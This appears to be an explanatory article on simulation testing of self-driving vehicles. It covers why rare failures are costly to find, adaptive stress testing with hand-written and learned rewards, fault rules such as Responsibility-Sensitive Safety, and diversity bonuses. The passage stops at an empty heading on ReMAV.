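# Searching for likely failures of self-driving vehicles with learned reward models

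## Why likely failures have to be searched for

Companies and researchers test self-driving vehicles in simulation as well as on the road. They run the driving software in a computer model of traffic and look for runs that end badly, for instance in a collision. Such runs are rare when the software is good, so a tester who simulates ordinary traffic may run millions of uneventful trips between failures. Many testers therefore search for failures by steering the simulation towards situations in which the software is likely to fail. In some of these searches, a model learned from data scores each situation, and the scores guide the search. Such a model is called a reward model, after the "reward" that guides programs in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning.

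The record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives an idea of how rare failures now are. The company reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury, against 0.21. Waymo's serious-injury rate amounts to about three crashes in total, regardless of fault. Three cases are very few to learn from, and waiting for more would mean waiting for more people to be seriously hurt.

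### The parts of a simulated test

A simulator stores the state of a small part of the world, meaning each road user's position, speed and heading, and updates it in short time steps. At each step, the driving software, called the system under test, receives an observation of its surroundings and returns a driving action, such as braking. The simulator then computes the next state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory. A disturbance is anything the tester changes during the run. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), whose test case was collision avoidance for aircraft, uses the word for any random influence on the environment, including gusts of wind and the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles.

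*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest test that still resembles driving. A car has to cross a four-way intersection while one other vehicle approaches. The car's sensor measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times in a run, with some error, and the software responds to each measurement by speeding up or slowing down along a fixed path. The disturbance is the sensor error, which consists of four numbers per measurement, so even this simple test has 92 error values per run that can combine.

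A tester who may set all 92 at will can make almost any car crash. The disturbance model connects the test to real driving. It is a probability distribution that gives the probability of each disturbance on the road. Wang and colleagues assume bell-shaped errors centred on zero, while other teams estimate the distribution from recordings. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 11,701 cases of one vehicle cutting in ahead of another from a public driving dataset, and used them to work out which gaps and speed differences occur when human drivers cut in.

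A mistake in the disturbance model affects every later estimate of how likely a failure is, so the model needs checking. Liu and colleagues simulated human drivers on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and found 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The two rates are close partly because the simulation is fitted to recorded crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that they adjust the simulated rates of human error, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, so that simulated crash frequencies match recorded ones.

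The tester also has to define the failure set, which is the set of states that count as failures. For Wang and colleagues' intersection, it contains the states in which the two vehicles touch. A search finds only failures that are in the set, and the obvious choice, collisions alone, can be too narrow. When Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, they found that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that the developers then repaired. A search for collisions alone would miss such a stop unless someone ran into the stationary car.

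Most of this work treats the driving software as a black box, which means the tester feeds it observations and records its actions without using any knowledge of how it works inside. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to any system whose internals are either unknown to the tester or too complex to reason about. A large neural network is a black box in this sense even to the people who trained it. The alternative is formal verification, which works on a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but has difficulty with large systems. Black-box testing works on nearly any system that runs. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested an aircraft system that they received as a compiled program with its internal state hidden. However, a black-box search that finds no failures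 doesn't prove that none exist; it gives only some grounds for confidence, depending on how good the search was.

Corso and colleagues divide the testing into three tasks. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failing sequence that is most probable under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system fails.

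### What random runs cost

The simplest approach to all three tasks is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing disturbances at random from the disturbance model, running the simulator and counting the failures. If m of N runs fail, m/N is an estimate of the failure probability p that is correct on average. The method doesn't assume anything about where the failures lie, so a wrong assumption about them can't bias the estimate. But when failures are rare, it takes a very large number of runs to find them.

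Suppose that the probability of failure, p, is one in a million per run. The first failure then takes 1/p runs on average, or a million. But the chance that N runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^N, which is still about 37% after a million runs. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about three million runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state that confidence that a failure rate is below some value ε takes at least 1/ε runs. In their example, a car company for which a single accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving has to drive at least 100 million test miles before it knows whether its car is worth deploying.

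Measuring the rate costs far more than finding one failure. The standard deviation of m/N is √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN) when p is small

For rare failures, the precision depends only on pN, the number of failures the tester can expect to see. A relative standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. *Safe Start* (2026), a study of decisions under extreme risk, uses the same expression to explain why the required sample "blows up" for tiny p. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives one in a million as an example of a probability for which plain sampling performs poorly.

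Actual crash rates show where the trouble begins. In simulation Autoware crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times as often as the average human driver in Michigan. Setting both beside Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes gives the following distances:

| Event | Rate per mile | Miles per event, on average | Miles for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
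| Any crash, Autoware in simulation | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | about 330 | about 33,000 |
| Any crash, human drivers in Michigan | 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 | about 33 million |
| Serious-injury crash, Waymo | about 10⁻⁸ | about 100 million | about 10 billion |

The rows count different kinds of crash, so they cannot be used to rank the drivers. They do show that random testing is enough to find crashes in poor software such as Autoware. But each tenfold gain in safety makes the random test ten times longer, and the test has to start over with each new version of the software.

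Wang and colleagues needed 707.2 million simulated runs to collect 1,028 failures at their intersection when the other vehicle came from the same road as the car under test, a rate of 1.45 in a million. For each of the other three approach roads, they needed between 2.5 million and 50 million runs to collect a similar or somewhat larger number of failures. All of these runs together took a computer cluster three weeks, even though the simulation had two vehicles, no camera images, and a sensor error set high enough "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". Realistic simulators are much slower. At one second per run, 100 million runs would take a single machine over three years.

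Random testing may find very few failures even if it runs for as long as training did. Uesato and colleagues studied two programs that had learned by trial and error in simulation. One controlled a humanoid body and had to keep it standing. After 300,000 training runs it fell about once in 110,000 runs, so a random test as long as the whole training would have found two or three falls. The other program drove a car around a track and typically took 1,000 runs to crash. Across five separately trained versions, though, this ranged from 200 runs to 2,700, so a tester can't know in advance how long to keep going.

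Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to two causes that make each other worse. Dangerous events are rare, and they occur in a space with very many variables, such as weather, road layout and the behavior of every other road user. A dangerous event may also require several small errors in a row, which is much less probable than any single error.

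### Rewards, written by hand and learned

A search needs something to steer by. Much of the work on driving software takes it from reinforcement learning, whose basic terms are few.

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a sequence of decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The reward is a number for each state, or for each state and action. The aim is a high total reward over a run, so a good policy may include actions that earn little at first but lead to a higher total. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error: the learning program tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions that brought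 higher totals. It doesn't need a formula for how the world behaves, as long as it can run the process repeatedly, which a black-box simulator allows.

In a failure search, the learner is the tester's program, not the car. Its actions are the disturbances, and the driving software is part of the environment it acts on. The program receives a high reward for a run in which the driving software fails or comes close to failing.

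Traditionally, a designer writes the reward by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. The designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer adds terms for those, and then has to decide how to weigh a metre of gap against a difference in speed. A rough formula works well enough for many tasks, but others take a lot of trial and error.

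A learned reward model replaces the formula with a function whose parameters are fitted to data. The function may be a weighted sum of features, such as gap and relative speed, or a neural network. The designer still chooses the data and the form of the function, and mistakes in those choices are harder to spot than mistakes in an explicit formula.

One way to learn a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers it from recorded behaviour. The method assumes that the driver was acting optimally for some unknown reward and looks for the reward that best explains the recording, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the behaviour that maximises it. Much of the method's appeal is that recordings of people driving are plentiful. Arora and Doshi also point out that a reward carries over to changed circumstances better than a policy does. For example,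 a preference for wide gaps still makes sense on a wet road, but braking habits learned on a dry road do not.

The weak point of learned reward models is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Methods therefore need further assumptions to choose one reward, and that choice is least reliable in states that the recordings never visited. This may be tolerable when the aim is only to imitate good driving, but it is a problem for a failure search, which explores those unvisited states.

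Besides inverse reinforcement learning, a learned score for such a search can come from the vehicle's own driving (as in the testing method ReMAV), from past failures (as in Uesato and colleagues' work), or from people who label situations as dangerous or safe. Rarity also makes these scores hard to learn, because ordinary driving data contain very little about failures. Liu and Feng note that in the perception tasks of self-driving vehicles, common cases often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for imbalanced data can handle about a thousand to one.

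### Two meanings of "likely failure"

"Likely failure" can mean a situation in which the software will probably fail, or a failure that is likely to happen on the road. Suppose that situation A, such as an ordinary left turn across traffic, occurs in 10% of trips, and the software fails there once in 100,000 times. Situation B, such as a lorry shedding its load in a tunnel, occurs once in ten million trips, and the software fails half the time.

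| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in 100 million trips | 10 million | 10 |
| Chance of failure at each occurrence | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Failures in 100 million trips | 100 | 5 |

Once the vehicle is in it, B is 50,000 times as dangerous as A. Yet A causes twenty times as many failures. The formula behind the table appears in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, where the crash rate is a sum over all situations x:

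P(failure) = Σ P(failure | x) · P(x)

P(failure | x) is how dangerous situation x is, and P(x) is how often it occurs in traffic. Liu and colleagues use the same product for single manoeuvres of nearby vehicles, multiplying how often human drivers make the manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it ends in a crash.

A search guided only by danger moves towards B, and then towards crashes that no software could avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A simulator can produce that crash on demand, but developers learn almost nothing from it. Ordinary situations seem to account for most of the harm. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

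Ignoring B would still be a mistake. Its small share of the failures depends on the estimate of one in ten million, and probabilities that small are the least reliable part of any disturbance model. A collection of 11,701 recorded manoeuvres is too small to establish one. If B is twenty times as common as the model assumes, it causes as many failures as A. A fault that appears half the time is also much easier to reproduce and repair than one that appears once in 100,000 times.

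Corso and colleagues define the most likely failure as a single trajectory, which is narrower than either everyday meaning. A kind of failure that can happen in thousands of slightly different ways can cause most of the crashes even though each of its trajectories is less probable than one freak accident. The failure distribution is the disturbance model restricted to runs that end in failure, so it preserves the relative probabilities of different kinds of failure. If A and B were the only ways to fail, it would give A about 95% of the probability.

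A score that predicts danger gives the probability that a situation x leads to failure, P(failure | x), but not the probability that x occurs, P(x). A search for failures that are likely on the road therefore also needs the disturbance model, which gives P(x). Importance sampling runs dangerous situations more often than they occur, then uses the disturbance model to correct for this when the tester counts the failures. Adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues' method, includes the disturbance model in the reward itself.

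## Setting up the search with a hand-written reward

Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing (AST) on aircraft software. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), using a small test in which a car approaches a pedestrian crosswalk. Several later studies used the same crosswalk scenario. The reward in these tests is a short formula that the tester writes by hand. Faults in this formula are part of the reason researchers later turned to rewards learned from data.

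### The crosswalk test

The car drives along a two-lane neighbourhood street. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2019), it starts 35 m from the crosswalk at 11.2 m/s (25 mph). A pedestrian starts 2 m away and crosses at 1 m/s. If neither changes speed, the car reaches the crosswalk after 3.1 seconds. By then the pedestrian has walked 3.1 m and is in or close to the car's path, so the car has to brake.

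The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that computes a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues changed it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and to ignore pedestrians who have not yet stepped off the kerb. The team knew that ignoring these pedestrians made the car unsafe, and wanted to see whether the search would exploit this.

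The tester first chooses the failure set, E. In the crosswalk example, E contains every state in which the car and the pedestrian collide, though the tester could add near misses.

The next step is to choose what the search can disturb. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues use six numbers for each pedestrian at each time step. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The search can find only failures that these numbers can produce. It will never find a skid on ice, for example, because none of them affects the tyres.

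The team models the disturbances with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions centred on zero, so on average the pedestrian keeps walking straight ahead and the sensors are accurate. They set the widths by hand and acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour would depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

Finally, the tester connects the search program to the simulator through three functions:

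- **Initialise** returns the simulator to its starting state.
- **Step** applies one set of disturbances, lets the car respond and advances the simulation by one time step. It returns the probability of the disturbances and whether the new state is in E.
- **Check for termination** reports whether the run is over, either because a failure has occurred or because the run has reached its maximum length, T.

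The program needs no other access, so AST works on black boxes. Some simulators don't let the tester set disturbances directly. For these, Lee and colleagues let the program choose a seed, the number that starts the simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the program can return to any earlier state by replaying the seeds that led to it, even if the state is hidden.

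### A reward for the most likely failure

AST looks for the sequence of disturbances a₀, a₁, …, aₙ that maximises

p(a₀ | s₀) × p(a₁ | s₁) × … × p(aₙ | sₙ)

on the condition that the run ends in E. Here p(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the disturbance model assigns to the disturbance aₜ in the state sₜ. Strictly it is a probability density, because the disturbances are continuous.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a run, whereas this objective is a product. Logarithms solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The reward at each step depends on which of three cases applies:

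| Case | Reward |
|---|---|
| The state is in E | 0 |
| The run reaches its maximum length without a failure | −α, a large penalty |
| Any other step | log p(aₜ \| sₜ) |

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the failing run with the highest sum is also the most probable failing run.

A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the tester disturbs only the pedestrian's forward acceleration, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the measured position, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Two sequences of disturbances, A and B, both end in a collision. Each differs from an undisturbed run in at most three steps:

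| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: acceleration, position error | 0.1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Step 2: acceleration, position error | 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Step 3: acceleration, position error | 0, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Distance from the expected value at each step, M | 1, 2.24, 2 | 0, 0, 5 |
| Summed log-likelihood, relative to no disturbance | −5 | −12.5 |
| Sum of −M | −5.24 | −5 |
| Sum of −log(1 + M) | −2.97 | −1.79 |

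A has several small errors in a row, while B has one large jolt. A's summed log-likelihood is 7.5 higher than B's, which makes A about 1,800 times as likely (e^7.5).

The last two rows of the table matter because the crosswalk studies don't add up log-likelihoods. They use the Mahalanobis distance, M, as a stand-in. It measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value, counted in standard deviations. For independent disturbances centred on zero,

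M = √((a₁/σ₁)² + (a₂/σ₂)² + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the separate disturbances in one step and σ₁, σ₂ their standard deviations. For Gaussian disturbances, log p equals −M²/2 plus a constant, so within a single step a smaller M always means a likelier disturbance. (The constant is best left out. With the standard deviations above it is +2.8 per step, and a program that kept it would gain by delaying the collision.)

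The likelihood of a whole run depends on the sum of the squared distances, but the published rewards leave out the square. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues add up −log(1 + M). *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) adds up −M. Both formulas rank B above A in the example. Without the squares, a program can earn a higher reward by concentrating its disturbances in a single step, so the failures these studies call "most likely" are only approximately the most likely. A reward of −M²/2 would remove the discrepancy for Gaussian disturbances.

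The signs in the reward function also need care. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* gives the step reward as −g(a) and recommends a g proportional to log P(a). A programmer who copied both literally would reward unlikely disturbances.

#### When the guarantee breaks

The most likely run is usually one in which nothing happens. In the example, an undisturbed run has a relative log-likelihood of 0, and only the penalty α keeps it from scoring highest. With α = 10,000, both collisions score far above it. With α = 3, the uneventful run scores −3, which is higher than A's score, so the program learns not to disturb the car. In general, α has to exceed the difference in log-likelihood between the most likely uneventful run and the most likely failure. With α = 3, the search ignores any failure that is more than e³ (about 20) times less likely than an uneventful run.

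Lee and colleagues use the miss distance as the penalty, which may be far too small on its own. A run that ends one metre short of a collision would lose only one point, while a run with the disturbances needed to cause the collision could lose several. The reward therefore also includes a bonus for failure, and the difference between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the points lost to those disturbances.

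Testers choose very large penalties because they don't know in advance how unlikely the most likely failure is. Such penalties can lead the search to less probable disturbances. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) found that, for a commercial truck's planner, lowering the penalty α from 10,000 to 500 made the disturbances more probable but roughly halved the share of runs with a collision.

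Testers often add heuristic terms to speed up the search. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues set the final penalty to 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance between car and pedestrian, so that early in training the program earns more reward for bringing them closer together. This term applies only to runs without a failure, so it doesn't change the order of the failures. A heuristic term added at every step can change that order, because failing runs collect it too. If each step with the pedestrian near the car earned one extra point, B would score higher than A by spending eight more steps near the car, and the most likely failure would no longer have the highest reward.

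### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared two ways of maximising the reward. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. It runs the simulator along one branch, records the total reward and returns more often to branches with high totals, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that takes the state and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws the next disturbance.

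Both methods found collisions from all three starting positions:

| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre of the lane | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
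| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The difference in steps is smaller than it looks because, for tree search, the team averaged the steps to a collision over 100 runs and then multiplied by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took an average of 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16.1 million steps. For the pedestrian 4 m away, one tree search reached a collision in far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning used.

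Deep reinforcement learning's advantage in reward is better supported. Tree search chose seeds, and each seed set all the disturbances in a step, so the search could not move a pedestrian without also adding small sensor errors, which accumulated over the run. Even after the team removed these errors from the reward calculation, tree search scored −71, −15 and −104, worse than deep reinforcement learning in every case.

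Both methods had to start again for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer removed this limitation by giving the network the starting conditions as an input. They let the car start anywhere between 26 m and 44 m away, with similar ranges for the pedestrian's position and both speeds, and divided this space into 32 regions. Tree search from the centre of each region found collisions in 21 of them, and the older kind of network found collisions in 29. The new network, trained once on the whole space, found collisions in all 32. The most likely collision did not start at the centre of any region, so testing only the 32 centres would have missed it.

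These results depend on the distance term, because the likelihood term does not guide the search towards a failure. For good software, the likelihood term steers the search away from failures, since it favours likely disturbances and failures take unlikely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) removed the distance term and moved the pedestrian's start 2 m farther back. Deep reinforcement learning, which had produced the most likely failures before the change, then found none in 100 rounds of training. Tree search still found some, but it stopped finding them when the team halved the time step, which doubled the number of decisions per run. Only Go-Explore, which stores promising points from earlier runs and starts new runs from them, still found failures.

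The comparison shows that deep reinforcement learning can fail completely when the reward doesn't indicate which collision-free runs came close to a collision. It can't show how much of the difficulty came from the missing term, because it changes two things at once and the average disturbance in the easier version already led to a collision.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Hundreds of thousands of steps are affordable at a simple crosswalk, but not in a simulator that renders camera images and runs a complete driving system. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*, therefore search in a cheap simulator and carry the result over to a detailed one. The backward algorithm comes from work on a video game, where it learned to play from a single recorded demonstration. Here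 the demonstration is a collision from the cheap simulator:

1. Run AST in the cheap simulator until it finds a collision.
2. Replay the same disturbances in the detailed simulator and record the states. The replay need not end in a collision.
3. Start training ten steps before the end of the recording.
4. Whenever a batch of runs contains a collision, move the starting point four steps back. If a fixed number of batches brings no collision, move it back anyway.
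5. If this happens five times in a row, reject the collision as a product of the cheap simulator's inaccuracy. Otherwise continue to the beginning of the run.

Near the end of the recording, only a few decisions remain, and random variation soon turns a near miss into a collision. Each move back adds a few decisions to a problem the network has already mostly solved. Rejecting a false collision usually takes little computation, because the early runs are short.

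The team made four pairs of simulators that differed in one respect each, and compared the backward algorithm with AST run directly in the detailed simulator. In three of the four they also tried starting from the network that had learned in the cheap simulator:

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, new network | Detailed steps, reused network | Detailed steps, AST alone |
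|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No laser-based perception | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 135,000 |

The method saves steps only in the detailed simulator. If steps in the simpler simulator took just as long, the backward algorithm with a new network would have done worse than AST alone in every row but the last. The benefit therefore depends on how much slower the detailed simulator is, and the difference can be very large. In DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by the chip company NVIDIA, the algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that rate, the 44,800 steps that AST alone needed at the simple crosswalk would take more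 than four days. The DriveSim trial still used the Intelligent Driver Model as the driving software, and the team did not run AST alone there for comparison.

Reusing the network was faster in every case in the table, but in other trials it found no failures where a new network did. The team suggests that the old network's disturbances may have varied too little for it to explore alternatives, and recommends starting with a new network if that happens.

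The method can also miss failures that occur only in the detailed simulator, such as those caused by a fault in image recognition, because the simpler simulator may have no corresponding failure from which to start the search. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer consider this acceptable for finding an instructive failure, but warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate if the method were used to calculate the total probability of failure.

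### Blameless cars and repeated failures

The reward treats all collisions alike, although many are not the car's fault. In two of the three tests by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, the pedestrian was to blame. For instance, with one pedestrian 2 m from the lane's centre, both methods made the pedestrian turn towards the approaching car. Only the test with the pedestrian 4 m from the centre exposed the car's known weakness, which was that it did not monitor pedestrians until they were in the road and so had very little time to react. The remedy is to make the car monitor the area beyond the kerb as well.

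Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found a more extreme form of the problem. They placed two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians at the crosswalk, and used tree search to find 25 failures. In all 25, the lead car stopped well ahead of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The likelihood term does not prevent this, because a pedestrian drifting towards a stopped car may be more probable under the disturbance model than the series of sensor errors needed to make a careful car drive on.

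The repetition has a separate cause. AST searches only for the most likely failure, and slight variations of that failure score almost as well. A list of the 25 best runs is therefore likely to contain 25 versions of the same event, a form of mode collapse. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports that AST tends to converge on similar failures.

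### Rewarding only failures that are the car's fault

To exclude blameless collisions, the tester needs a definition of fault that a computer can apply. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They designed RSS as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, formalising five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

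The first rule requires a safe distance. Suppose that the car in front brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The driver behind takes some time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The distance is safe if the two cars still don't touch:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during the response time, b_min is the rear car's minimum braking and b_max is the front car's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

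In the test with two cars, the rear car starts at 12.5 m/s and the front car at 11.1 m/s. Corso, Du and colleagues set a to a tenth of the acceleration of gravity (0.98 m/s²) and both braking rates to seven tenths (6.86 m/s²). With a response time of half a second, the formula gives

d = 6.25 + 0.12 + 12.30 − 8.98 = 9.7 m

The team actually used a response time of zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay, and this reduces the safe distance to 2.4 m. Fault therefore depends on the parameters. A rear car 5 m behind would be at fault for following too closely under the longer response time, but not under a response time of zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, since assuming that the front car may brake very hard would make normal traffic impossible. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would be 18.7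 m.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. Each road user must then make a proper response. For example, a car that is too close behind another must brake at b_min or harder once its response time is over. If there is a crash, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. A car that has stopped for a pedestrian has responded properly, so it is not responsible if the pedestrian then walks into it.

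Corso, Du and colleagues built this test into the reward in two places. A collision now counts as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. For all other runs, the fraction of improper steps replaces the distance to the pedestrian in the final penalty. This fraction is meant to lead the search towards runs in which the car responds improperly, just as the distance led it towards near misses.

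They trained one network with the original reward and one with the new reward, in a scenario with one pedestrian, and drew 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping when the pedestrian walked out in front of it.

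No blameless collisions remained, largely because the new definition of failure excluded them. The search still found plenty of collisions after the easy ones no longer counted as failures, which is the more informative result. However, the team used only the distance rules, so a car that caused a crash by taking another's right of way could still be classed as blameless.

The problem persists in newer search methods. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, note that many testing methods still reward all collisions equally, and that learned adversaries exploit this with manoeuvres such as cutting in so close that the car behind has no time to react. Their adversary, a vehicle on a simulated highway, earns 30 points for a collision if it kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Otherwise, it loses points in proportion to how far it fell short of that distance. Their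 safe-distance formula is much like that of RSS, with a response time of 0.2 seconds and an added margin of 5 m. The rule also excludes every collision in which the adversary accelerates into the back of the car under test.

### Rewarding failures that differ

Corso, Du and colleagues' second repair addresses repetition. It pays a bonus for each failure according to how much it differs from the failures already found. To compare two trajectories, the program cuts each into the same number of segments, n, and finds the central point of each segment. The dissimilarity is the average distance between corresponding points:

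D = (1/n) × (sum over i of the distance between the i-th point of one path and the i-th point of the other)

Two paths that run side by side one metre apart have a dissimilarity of one metre. The program previously earned zero when a run ended in failure. It now earns the run's average dissimilarity to the best failures on its list, multiplied by a weight that the tester chooses.

The team repeated the test with two cars and two pedestrians, with the same number of search iterations:

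| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car comes too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now exposed flaws in the driving software. In four, the lead car braked too weakly for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car followed too closely. The pedestrian caused the other 15, which still appeared because the measure compares only the paths taken. It treats a pedestrian walking into a stopped car from the left as very different from one walking into it from the right. The fault rules would exclude both cases, but the team left combining them with the path measure to future work.

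The bonus goes to failing runs, so an unusual failure can outrank a likelier one. A tester who sets the bonus's weight high gets a more varied list of failures, but can no longer say that the top run is the most likely failure.

### Where hand-written rewards run out

All of these rewards depend on a disturbance model that gives each disturbance a probability, and on heuristics devised in advance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) describes a test in which both are hard to supply. The car under test drives on a three-lane highway, and AST controls the eight vehicles nearest to it. At every step, AST chooses one of five actions for each vehicle: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, brake or carry on.

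The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help here, because the difference between a lane change and braking can't be measured in standard deviations. Estimating the probabilities directly from recordings is difficult, because eight vehicles with five actions each have 390,625 possible combinations at every step, and the probability of each combination changes with the traffic. The tester also can't estimate each vehicle's probabilities separately and multiply them, because a driver is much more likely to brake when the driver in front does.

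One alternative is to drop the probability and guide the search with a heuristic alone. Du and Driggs-Campbell first tried the distance to the next vehicle ahead in the car's lane. In a typical failure from this search, the car followed too closely and changed lanes too near the vehicle in front of it, and the distance ahead can reflect both dangers. The car also cut in front of other vehicles and forced them to brake, but only in their examples from searches with other rewards. Three sample runs are only an illustration, but the reward could plausibly explain the difference, because a reward that measures only the distance ahead doesn't account for danger to vehicles behind the car.

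A tester could add reward terms for vehicles behind and alongside, but would have to weigh each against the rest. Du and Driggs-Campbell instead had people label states as dangerous or safe and trained a classifier on the labels. The resulting reward has no probability term, so the search targets situations that endanger the car, however rare they are on the road.

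## Learning a reward model from the vehicle's own driving

Labelling dangerous states takes people's time, whereas every simulated trip automatically produces a recording of ordinary driving. Almost nothing goes wrong in these recordings, but Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, use them to decide where to look for failures. They train a model on what the vehicle normally does, use it to score each step of a new run, and add a little noise whenever the score is unusually low. They reason that the vehicle is "less confident" at these moments, so a small disturbance may be enough to make it fail.

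The failure rate was three times as high with noise in about a tenth of the steps as with noise in every step. The experiment lacks the comparison that could show whether the low scores made the difference, and even a perfect version of the score would not measure confidence.

### The vehicle and its imitator

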